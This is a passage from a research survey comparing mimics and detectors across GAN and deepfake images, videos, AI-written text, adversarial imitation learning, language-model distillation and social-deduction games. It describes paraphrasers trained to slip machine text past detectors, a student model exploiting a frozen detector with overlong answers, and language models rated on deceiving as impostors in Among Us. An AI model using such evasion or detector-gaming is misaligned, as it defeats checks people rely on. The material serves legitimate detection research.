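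This protection depends on the length of the seed. If the 50-bit seeds in Chen and colleagues' experiment all give different strings, about 40 million samples have an even chance of containing a duplicate, which a computer could easily find. With a 200-bit seed and a correspondingly longer output, an even chance of a duplicate would require about $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ samples.

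## Whether a fresh detector still catches a trained mimic

The generator in a GAN learns to fool one discriminator, which may have forgotten old imitations or memorized its genuine samples. A fresh detector, trained after the mimic is finished, starts without these weaknesses. Arjovsky and Bottou's fresh detectors were 100% accurate against a DCGAN, but each was tested only on images from the generator it had trained on. A newspaper checking a photograph rarely knows which generator might have made it, so it needs a detector that also works on unfamiliar ones.

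### A detector trained on one GAN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a classifier on 720,000 images. Half were genuine photographs, and the rest came from 20 generators of one GAN design, ProGAN, each trained on a different category of image. They tested the classifier on ten other kinds of generator and measured its average precision, which is 100% if it ranks every fake as more suspicious than every genuine image, and about 50% if it ranks them at random. The table gives results for six of the ten, with and without random blurring and compression of the training images.

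| Generator | Trained against a detector | Plain training images | Blurred and compressed training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Yes | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | Yes | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| CycleGAN | Yes | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| GauGAN | Yes | 67.0% | 98.1% |
| CRN | No | 93.5% | 98.9% |
| IMLE | No | 90.3% | 99.5% |

Blurring and compression helped on most generators, but average precision fell from 93.6% to 63.9% on a network that sharpens photographs, probably because its output can be detected only from the finest detail. StyleGAN2 came out after Wang and colleagues first wrote up their work, and a version of their classifier scored 99.1% on it without retraining. Frank and Holz (2021) repeated the study and confirmed that more varied training images help a detector recognize images from unfamiliar generators.

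CRN and IMLE were trained without a discriminator, yet the classifier detected their images as easily as those from GANs. The traces these images share therefore cannot come only from adversarial training.

### Why generators leave traces

All eleven generators enlarge a small grid of numbers in stages until it is a full image. Suppose one stage doubles a row of pixels by copying each value, so that 3, 7, 4 becomes 3, 3, 7, 7, 4, 4. The first pixel now always matches the second, and the third matches the fourth, but the second and third usually differ. Photographs don't have this repeating two-pixel pattern. Later stages smooth it, but a faint version can remain across the whole image.

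Frequency analysis breaks an image down into waves of different widths, so a faint regular pattern shows up as a few bright spots. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) found such patterns in GAN images and attributed them to the steps in which the generator enlarges the image. Of the three enlargement methods it compared, the more elaborate ones left weaker traces. *Fighting Deepfakes by Detecting GAN DCT Anomalies* (Giudice, Guarnera and Battiato, 2021) found frequencies specific to each GAN design, which can be used to identify the generator.

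Regular patterns are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues saw them in images from most of their generators but found few in images from ProGAN, the only generator their classifier had trained on, so the classifier must have learned other low-level traces too. For most generators, its scores were largely unrelated to how realistic an image looked.

It is also unclear why GAN training does not remove the traces. The generator may be unable to avoid them, or the discriminator may not penalize them enough. Wang and colleagues point out that no GAN of the time reached equilibrium in training, so the generator's output never fully matched the real data.

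### Five rounds of generators and detectors

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) alternated between training generators and training fresh detectors. They first trained a pool of StyleGAN2 generators on face photographs, then trained classifiers on images from 15 of these generators and tested the classifiers on images from others in the pool.

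In the next round, they trained new generators from scratch. These had to fool a frozen classifier from each earlier round as well as their usual discriminators. They then trained new classifiers on the new generators' images, and so on for five rounds. The table shows the percentage of generated faces that each round's classifiers caught.

| Classifiers | Round 1 generators | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
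|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 3 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 4 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |

All the classifiers accepted at least 95% of genuine photographs. The side trained last won decisively. New generators' faces got past the old classifiers at least about 95% of the time, and new classifiers then caught most of the new generators' faces.

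In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment, the generators produced worse images as they learned to exploit a frozen detector. In the StyleGAN2 experiment, the Fréchet inception distance stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 in every round, presumably because each generator also had to fool a discriminator that was still learning. StyleGAN2 could therefore avoid its original traces with no visible loss of image quality, but ordinary training had not required it to. It left new traces, which were largely the same across generators trained independently in the same round.

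A simpler GAN, a DCGAN that Pathak and Dufour trained on handwritten digits, learned to fool the particular classifier it faced but not similar classifiers. Pushing it harder ruined the digits.

The newer classifiers were not generally better than the older ones. The classifiers from rounds 2 to 5 caught less than 1% of first-round faces because they had never trained on them. A bank that kept only its latest detector could start accepting the oldest forgeries again. Running all five detectors would cover every round, but if each wrongly flags up to 5% of genuine samples, together they could flag as many as 25%.

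The generators also needed this kind of memory. When each generator was trained to fool only the previous round's classifier, it returned to traces that the classifier from two rounds earlier could catch. The generators then alternated between two sets of traces, a form of cycling across whole training runs.

A detector can also be unfamiliar to a generator because of its design. When generators were trained to fool one ResNet-50 classifier, other ResNet-50s caught them only 5% of the time, but Inception-v3 classifiers, which have a different structure, caught them 51% of the time. Both kinds of classifier had trained on the same round of generators, so the Inception-v3 classifiers' advantage did not come from later training.

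### Images and videos from diffusion models

Diffusion models usually train without a detector, although some have an adversarial finishing stage. They were not trained to fool an older detector, so when one fails on their output, the reason may be that they leave different traces from the ones it learned.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives results for 33 generators that were not in the study's training data. A detector called FOX was 99.8% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 91.0% on Midjourney 6.1, but only 72.9% on GPT-Image-1.5 and 76.3% on GPT-Image-2.

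Better training data can make a detector much more accurate. In *SSAFE* (2026), a detector trained on 288,000 images from two generation methods correctly classified 68.9% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 72.7% from GPT-Image-1. Training on 10,000 carefully chosen images from eight methods raised these figures to 99.0% and 94.2%, and the detector wrongly flagged only 1.7% of genuine photographs.

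*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector that its developers keep updating. They tested it on 21 generators and measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.997 even on Firefly Image 2, one of the hardest generators for this detector.

Detectors do much worse on images that circulate online as evidence for news stories and other claims. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems, five of which appear below. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on fake images and its accuracy on genuine ones.

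| System | Balanced accuracy, eight earlier benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, circulating images | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 90.9% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| UniGenDet | 77.3% | 67.7% | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

*UniGenDet* (2026) trains an image generator and a detector in one loop so that each improves the other. In a test, its detector had the highest balanced accuracy of six specialist vision-language systems, but seven of eight general-purpose AI models scored higher.

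When fakes are rare, even Gemini's low false-positive rate can make most of its alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake, Gemini would catch 60 of them and wrongly flag about 155 real photographs.

The drop from earlier benchmarks has several possible causes besides better generators. Some images are genuine photographs with a small AI edit, and many were compressed or screenshotted. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edits, and for 17 of them most systems accepted both versions. General-purpose models also had information that a visual detector lacks. They sometimes used a watermark or background information that an event had not happened, and cropping away the surrounding post lowered the share of fakes they caught by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

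Video detectors face a similar problem. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on short clips of people speaking, made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of altered faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, the best detector missed 36% of fakes and flagged 36% of genuine videos. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports similarly weak results for two general video classifiers, which had average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56 on commercial generators.

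Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from just one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, though it had trained on neither. But its AUROC stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0, and retraining on either of two other generators helped little or not at all on average. Generators from different companies can evidently share traces, but it is hard to predict which ones do.

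### Written text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, again without a detector. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared tools for recognizing text written by these models. The test used 1,992 human-written passages, from novel excerpts to restaurant reviews (The Decoder, *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*). The machine-written passages came from four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Only the commercial detector Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research brief on the study (2025).

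Telling a language model to disguise its style does not necessarily defeat detection. The organizers of PAN's annual contest, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, told their language models to do this. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) describes the second-place system, which had a mean score of 0.974 out of 1, and credits careful selection of training data for its performance on unfamiliar text.

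Texts of mixed authorship are harder to classify. Bevendorff and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* how well 21 systems sorted texts into categories such as machine-written and then edited by a person. The best system's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.65 out of 1. This task differs from separating two sources because a mixed text partly belongs to both.

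### Text detectors trained against a rewriter

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) applies the GAN idea to text to produce a good detector rather than a good mimic. It started with 160,000 human documents and had a language model continue the opening of each. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrote the machine text and received a higher reward when the detector scored the result as more likely to be human. The detector trained on the human text, the original machine text and the rewrites. Training alternated between the paraphraser and the detector until the detector stopped improving on a separate validation set.

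The table shows AUROC averaged over eight language models and four collections of text. Log rank, an older method, measures how predictable each word is to a language model.

| Text to detect | RADAR | Log rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine text | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.209 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo, absent from training | 0.857 | 0.426 |

The detector was clearly ahead at the end. It recognized its partner's rewrites more easily than the original machine text, but the same rewrites pushed four of the six older detectors below 0.3, far worse than guessing. The mimic therefore failed against its training partner but fooled detectors it had not trained against, the reverse of what happened with StyleGAN2. However, Hu and colleagues kept the version of the detector that did best in validation, so the results come from a point in training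 that favored the detector.

RADAR's detection ability also transferred unevenly between language models. The detector trained on Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, reached 95% of the LLaMA-trained detector's AUROC on LLaMA text, but the LLaMA-trained detector reached only 68% of the Vicuna-trained detector's AUROC on Vicuna text. RADAR has also since lost its lead. *WaveDetect* (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 for RADAR on text from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for Binoculars, a statistical method that needs no adversarial training.

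In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called GREATER against an adversary that makes small changes to machine-generated text. They updated both at every training step, so the detector faced gradually harder examples. They then tested the finished detector against 17 kinds of alteration and attack. The table shows how often each kind passed machine-generated text off as human.

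| Opponent of the finished detector | Ordinary detector | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Average of 11 kinds of alteration, including paraphrasing | 33.8% | 17.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of five other adaptive attacks | 60.1% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6% | 71.0% | 46.1% |

RADAR performed best against paraphrasing, the only threat it had trained on, and worse against most others. GREATER's defense carried over to attacks it had not trained on, but its own adversary still succeeded almost half the time. All six adaptive attacks could adjust to the finished detector, but five rarely succeeded, so moving last was not enough by itself.

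Later work gives the adversary more to learn from. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a language model rewrites text using its own earlier attempts and the detector's output for each, while the detector learns from only a few labeled examples.

### The last mover or the converging mimic

These results could mean that the advantage goes to whichever side trained most recently, which is the last-mover hypothesis. Or they could mean that the advantage shifts steadily to the mimic, because its imitations get closer to the target and leave fewer differences for any detector to find.

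Pathak and Dufour's experiment is the best evidence for the first reading, because the lead changed hands with every round of training. SSAFE and the retrained video detector also fit it, since both recovered much of their accuracy with new data and no new method. The hypothesis also implies that timing matters, because a forger can test today's work only against today's detectors, while someone can examine the published image years later with a detector trained on its generator.

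The same experiment weakly supports the second reading. New classifiers caught 99.3% of fakes in the first round but 85.8% in the fifth. The decline is uncertain because individual results in the last round had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Five rounds are also too few to show whether the decline would continue.

The total variation distance limits how accurate a detector can be, so that distance is at least the share of fakes a detector catches minus the share of genuine samples it flags. In the fifth round that difference was at least 0.858 − 0.05, or about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the generated faces were still far from the target. A detector's failure does not put an upper limit on the distance, because a better detector might succeed. The low scores on GPT-Image-2 and the DF26 videos are therefore weak evidence of convergence.

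Human judgment is an even less reliable guide. Volunteers in the DF26 study called 25.2% of clips from one version of the LTX 2.3 generator fake, along with 24.0% of genuine clips, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. Yet three of the automatic detectors reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips, among their better results, which means this mimic had converged for human receivers but not for those detectors.

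A stronger sign of convergence would be a fresh detector that performs poorly even on the generator it trained on. The retrained video detectors came close, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83 on new scenes from their own training generators. But each had trained on only one of the three kinds of scene, which included 71 genuine clips, so they may just have needed more data.

To separate the two readings, researchers would need to run a longer version of Pathak and Dufour's experiment, with current generators and many more rounds. They would give each new detector the same amount of training data and computing power, then compare the share of fakes each one caught at a fixed false-positive rate. If all that matters is which side trained last, that share should drop each time the mimic retrains and return to the same level each time the detector does. If the distributions are converging, the level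 it returns to should keep falling.

A fall in the accuracy of fresh detectors could also mean that the detectors are too small, as in Arora and colleagues' theorem. To check, the researchers would have to repeat the late rounds with larger detectors, other designs and several samples from each source. If accuracy recovered, the mimic would have learned to fool a particular kind of detector without matching its target.

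## AI agents trained to pass as other agents

An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A mimic has to copy this behavior, and one early mistake can take it into situations that its target never faced. A fake photograph doesn't have this problem because it is complete before a detector examines it.

The most direct method is behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict the target's action in each recorded situation. Its errors compound because, after one mistake, the clone may face situations its training data doesn't cover. A clone that errs on 1% of its steps makes at least one error in 63% of hundred-step episodes. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, discusses compounding errors together with covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations a clone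 trains on and those it meets in use. Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid that mismatch.

### How a policy learns from a detector

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) calls the agent that supplies the examples a teacher. The teacher can be a person or a program, and need not be an expert.

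In GAIL, the mimic's policy first acts in the environment, producing a pair of state $s$ and action $a$ at each step. The detector then trains to tell these pairs from the teacher's. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) shows that the detector's objective is the 2014 GAN objective with state–action pairs in place of photographs, so its score $D$ again estimates the probability that a sample is genuine.

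A GAN updates its generator by passing the detector's gradient back through the image. GAIL can't update the mimic this way because the gradient would have to pass through the environment, which can't be differentiated. It instead converts the detector's score into a reward and uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them. Because later rewards count too, the policy learns to return to situations the teacher would be in, which a clone never practices. The updated policy then produces new behavior, and the cycle repeats.

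Ho and Ermon showed that if the next state depends only on the current state and action, the distribution of state–action pairs determines the policy in every state it visits. A mimic that matches the teacher's distribution therefore behaves like the teacher in those states, and the best detector gives every pair a score of ½, as in the ideal GAN.

Converting the detector's scores to rewards creates a problem that GANs don't have. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive. It is about 0.69 per step when the detector can only guess, so a mimic can collect more reward by taking longer than a teacher that finishes quickly. Another, $\log D$, is always negative and favors ending the episode early. Adding the two gives $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is zero when the detector can't tell the mimic from the teacher. The choice matters enough that *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial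 Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better reward functions.

A detector that judges one pair at a time can also miss inconsistency. If half of all drivers always pass an obstacle on the left and the other half always pass on the right, a mimic that picks a side at random each time produces the same mix of pairs. The detector would have to follow one driver past several obstacles to distinguish the two.

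### Proofs, fixes and a very large ablation

Ho and Ermon identified the equilibrium but did not prove that alternating updates reach it. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that training approaches a stationary point when the detector is a kernel function, but the policy at that point may not match the teacher's. In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2021), Guan, Xu and Liang proved that training converges to the teacher's policy with several standard reinforcement learning methods if the objective is strongly concave in the detector's parameters.

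Strong concavity means that the objective curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so the detector is always pulled toward a single best response. The Dirac-GAN with $f(t)=t$ lacks this curvature because its objective is linear in the detector's slope $\psi$. A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ supplies it. The theorem therefore requires the same kind of damping that makes a GAN converge, which an ordinary deep detector does not guarantee.

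In practice, GAIL oscillates. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analyzed this with control theory in *C-GAIL*. GAIL oscillates partly because it usually gives the policy a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. Once the policy imitates the teacher perfectly and the detector scores all behavior the same, only the bonus still influences the policy, and it moves the policy away from the teacher. C-GAIL adds a term that pulls the detector's scores toward ½. Luo, Pearce and colleagues proved that their controller makes the equilibrium stable in a simplified setting where each episode lasts one step. On simulated robots, adding the practical version to the original GAIL and to a later variant helped the policy reach the teacher's level sooner, with smaller oscillations, and match the teacher's behavior more closely.

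The C-GAIL term would not help the Dirac-GAN, because that model's detector scores the only genuine sample ½ regardless of the detector's slope. The term works like the damping that occurs naturally when genuine samples differ from one another.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), the largest test of such choices, varied more than 50 design decisions across over 500,000 trained agents. Restraining the detector mattered on the harder tasks, but ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, often did as well as the gradient penalty designed for GANs. Most of the evidence on GAIL's stability comes from copying programs, but the study found that settings tuned on demonstrations from programs could do poorly with human ones.

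### Students that imitate a stronger language model

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same design to language models. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", a process called distillation. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioral cloning for text.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained student models to imitate a teacher through a contest with a detector. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, supplied answers to about 200,000 prompts, and the students had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The detector started as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. Before the contest, both trained for one pass through the data, the student by ordinary imitation and the detector on the student's answers. During the contest, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt,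 and the detector compared each with the teacher's answer using the paired loss that R3GAN also uses. Reinforcement learning then favored the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means parity with its own reference answers. The largest student's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary imitation and 51.7 for the teacher. The table shows how much a 7-billion-parameter student's scores depended on the balance between the players.

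| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7 |
| Ordinary imitation | 49.2 |
| Adversarial | 50.8 |
| Adversarial, student not warmed up | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, detector not warmed up | 49.0 |
| Adversarial, detector twice the size | 50.5 |

Using an unprepared detector removed the whole benefit. A larger, stronger detector did not help here either, and with a 3-billion-parameter student it lowered the score by 1.1 points.

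Adversarial training improved the students but did not make them indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat. On the main test set, the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 329 for the teacher and 319 for a student trained by ordinary imitation. A detector could have used length alone as evidence. In a toy version with ten possible outputs, the adversarial student also concentrated on the parts of the target distribution it could reach, while the ordinary student spread its outputs over all of them. Ye and colleagues regard this narrowing as an advantage for distillation, and it may improve the quality of single answers, but it would be a weakness in a mimic whose outputs were repeatedly compared with the target's.

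### What happens when the detector stops learning

Ye and colleagues also trained a detector on a student's answers for two passes through the data, froze it, and then let the student learn against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a flaw in the detector by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, which scored well despite being far from anything the teacher produced. When the detector kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The frozen image detectors in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment misled their generators in the same way, even though those generators had full gradients and this student had only scores. Ye and colleagues published the best-graded versions of their students among those with answers of acceptable length, so the selection would have hidden some drift in length.

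A fixed judge can fail even if it is the model being imitated, because it can give a high score to an answer it would not write. In some forms of distillation, the teacher scores the student's answers by the probabilities it assigns to them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's answers by this score before training. In one pairing of models, better answers scored higher, but in another the highest scores went to rare pathological answers, which training then made common until the student collapsed. The study reports that excluding such answers from the updates let training recover, and that starting from a cleaner student avoided the collapse.

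A detector that keeps learning can instead forget what it learned earlier. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tracked the accuracy of the detector in Ye and colleagues' method over 748 updates, each time using answers from the current student. They then replaced half of each detector batch with earlier comparisons.

| Detector's accuracy on the current student | Latest answers only | Half from earlier updates |
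|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Times below 50% | 6 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the detector would do no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. Its average accuracy was far from that for almost the whole run, but the student improved anyway. The detector's accuracy fell below 50% six times, when the student had overtaken it, and recovered each time.

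Ma and colleagues use the formula for the best detector to explain why memory helps. In paired comparison, this detector gives an answer a score of $\log(\tau/q)$ plus a constant, where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer and $q$ is its probability in the detector's supply of fakes. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the latest student does the reverse. The best detector then scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half of the fakes instead come from recent students that gave each answer half the time, the lead falls to 2.01. The detector still ranks A first but reacts less to a temporary swing in the student's answers. The pool held only about 16 updates' worth of answers, but it still raised average grades by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two student families and three judges. However, the accuracy figures come from a single run and reflect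 changes in the student as well as the detector.

The contest may not be needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, collected the untrained student's answers once and then taught the student to prefer the teacher's answers to these. This matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about 4 hours instead of 40. Refreshing the student's answers midway made the results worse, which they attribute to the new answers no longer being clearly inferior. Much of the gain in quality may come from showing the student its own characteristic mistakes, and a fixed collection of them is enough when the teacher is much stronger. However, GPT-4o's grades do not measure how well either kind of student would pass as GPT-5-Chat.

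*The Distillation Game* (2026) models a developer who defends against imitation by releasing an altered version of the teacher model whose answers are less useful for copying. Prinia eggs similarly evolve away from the cuckoo finch's, but the teacher must also remain useful to honest customers.

### Imitating experts, with an option to call a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used expert answers as the target for models that reason before answering. The same language model is both the mimic and the detector. It answers a question, then reads its answer beside the expert's and reasons about them in words before choosing which one it thinks is the expert's or declaring a tie.

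Allowing the detector to call a tie addresses a problem at the equilibrium, where the imitation is perfect. A detector forced to choose there can only guess, which gives the mimic random rewards that disrupt its training. On the mathematical tasks, the detector scores 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to call a tie unless it expects to be right more than 55% of the time. The mimic receives 0.6 for a tie. The detector can therefore stop discriminating when it can't tell the mimic from the original, much as a gradient penalty lets the Dirac-GAN's detector settle at a slope of zero.

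On a number puzzle, the method reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for ordinary imitation and 57.7% for training with a program that checks the answers. On a set of harder mathematical problems, removing the tie lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Removing the store of all earlier answers, which normally supplied half of the detector's comparisons, caused the largest drop, to 35.4%. Without the store, the mimic cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the detector, which repeatedly lost the ability to catch them.

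Rewards were steady on both mathematical tasks. When the model wrote poems, both players' rewards oscillated, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to GAN detectors that overfit to temporary quirks, and they also suggest that several styles may be equally good. Their settings suggest another possible cause. For poetry, the detector's reward for a tie was only 0.5, the same as it would get by guessing, so it had no incentive to stop discriminating. The poetry runs also differed in other ways, and no experiment separates these causes.

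More detailed scoring can make a mimic less accurate. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained detectors to score reasoning at different intervals. For one model on school mathematics, accuracy was 85.8% with scoring only at the end, 78.8% with scoring at every 15th token and 38.4% with scoring at every token, compared with 70.1% for ordinary imitation. They attribute the instability to scoring every token, which amplifies the detector's misclassifications and makes the mimic's rewards noisier. To keep the detectors from relying on style alone, they counted the mimic's reasoning as genuine if it reached the expert's answer, and added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the fakes.

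Fanconi and colleagues warn that a mimic can learn to confuse the detector without learning to reason like the expert. In some of their training runs, the detector's accuracy fell toward 50%, as it would with a successful mimic, but the mimic's performance on new problems did not rise at the same time.

### Deceiving and detecting in the same game

Social-deduction games give both the mimic and the detector something to win, whereas in distillation the detector exists to improve the mimic. In *Among Us*, a few impostors pose as crew members and eliminate the others, while the crew tries to finish its tasks or vote the impostors out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play a text version of the game and gave each model separate chess-style ratings for deceiving as an impostor and detecting impostors as a crew member. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much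 better at deceiving than at detecting. If that kind of training reflects the direction of AI progress, the ability to deceive was improving faster than the ability to detect deception.

If a new generation of models gained 300 points at deceiving and 100 at detecting, impostors that had been evenly matched with the crew would lead by 200 points, which on the usual chess scale predicts winning 76% of games. But the ratings compare different models at one time and do not track two players as they train against each other. They also mix deception and detection with other skills, because an impostor has to plan as well as lie and a crew can win by working quickly.

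Detection may also lag because developers seldom train models for it. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained crew members to identify the impostor from the discussion and rewarded messages that helped others do so. Their crews won twice as often as crews trained with standard reinforcement learning. Because training closes the gap this readily, the advantage seems to go to whichever side trained last rather than permanently to liars.

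### Cooperating only with lookalikes

An agent may also benefit from passing as another because the resemblance earns it cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they meet only once.

In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for two agents to cooperate. Each agent receives one number that measures how different their policies are, and can base its action on that number. They proved that, with a suitable measure, this supports the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's source code. In their experiments, neural networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies could then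 reach partial cooperation by taking turns learning best responses.

An invented example shows why it can be stable. Cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Each agent has a threshold $\theta$ and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Two agents with $\theta=1$ always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold by a small amount $\delta$, it cooperates less often by $2\delta$, because its standard is stricter and the measured difference is larger. Its partner cooperates less often by $\delta$. The change saves $2\delta c$ and loses $\delta b$, so it doesn't pay if $b > 2c$. (Two agents that never cooperate are also in equilibrium, which is why the starting point matters.)

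The example assumes that neither agent is trying to manipulate the measurement. An impostor would try to get a low number while keeping a different policy, and the measurement would then act as the discriminator in a GAN. Each agent is also the target that an impostor must imitate, since it compares its partner with itself, as a drongo compares an egg with its own clutch.

### How good the detector has to be

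Suppose agents accept a fraction $\beta$ of genuine partners and a fraction $\alpha$ of impostors, and cooperate only with those they accept. Two genuine agents each earn $\beta(b-c)$ on average. An impostor that never cooperates earns $\alpha b - m$, where $m$ is what the disguise costs it. A rare impostor therefore does worse than the agents it copies if

$$\alpha < \beta\left(1-\frac{c}{b}\right) + \frac{m}{b}.$$

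The table uses $\beta = 0.95$ and assumes that disguise is free. Its last column gives the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of genuine agents and impostors.

| Cost of cooperating as a share of its benefit | Impostors it can afford to accept | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fewer than 85.5% | 55% |
| 33% | Fewer than 63.3% | 66% |
| 50% | Fewer than 47.5% | 74% |
| 90% | Fewer than 9.5% | 93% |

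When cooperation lowers an agent's payoff only slightly, a mediocre detector is enough to sustain it. At the equilibrium of the ideal GAN, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and no detector is good enough. Cooperation then survives only if $m > \beta c$, meaning that the disguise lowers an agent's payoff by more than the cooperation it avoids would. In the two-cost extension of the Dirac-GAN, the loss from disguise could keep the disguise imperfect. The inequality here specifies how large that loss must be for cooperation to survive.

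The condition applies when impostors are rare. As they become common, they meet fewer agents to exploit and their payoff falls, as it does for Batesian mimics, but the payoff of genuine agents falls even more. With $b = 3c$ and 60% of impostors accepted, genuine agents do better only while impostors make up less than about 14% of the population. With 30% accepted, the limit is about 77%. A detector that can stop a few impostors from spreading may therefore be unable to reverse an invasion once impostors are common.

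### What the impostor can learn about the detector

GAIL and the language-model students show that a mimic can learn from the detector's scores alone, without its gradient. The evolved mimics of Le Clei and Bellec received only one score per generation, yet they came to follow the rise and fall of the target's score during an episode. An impostor that finds out only whether each partner cooperated gets less information, and it may lose its reputation while it experiments.

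Similarity-based cooperation can reveal much more than that, because the test of similarity is part of the cooperating policy. Anyone who obtains a copy of a cooperator also obtains its detector, and can search for a disguise in private with full gradients. Copies of one policy can recognize each other because they are alike, but they also share the same blind spots, so one successful disguise works on all of them. Pathak and Dufour's generators likewise fooled other classifiers of the design they had trained against far more often than classifiers of a different design.

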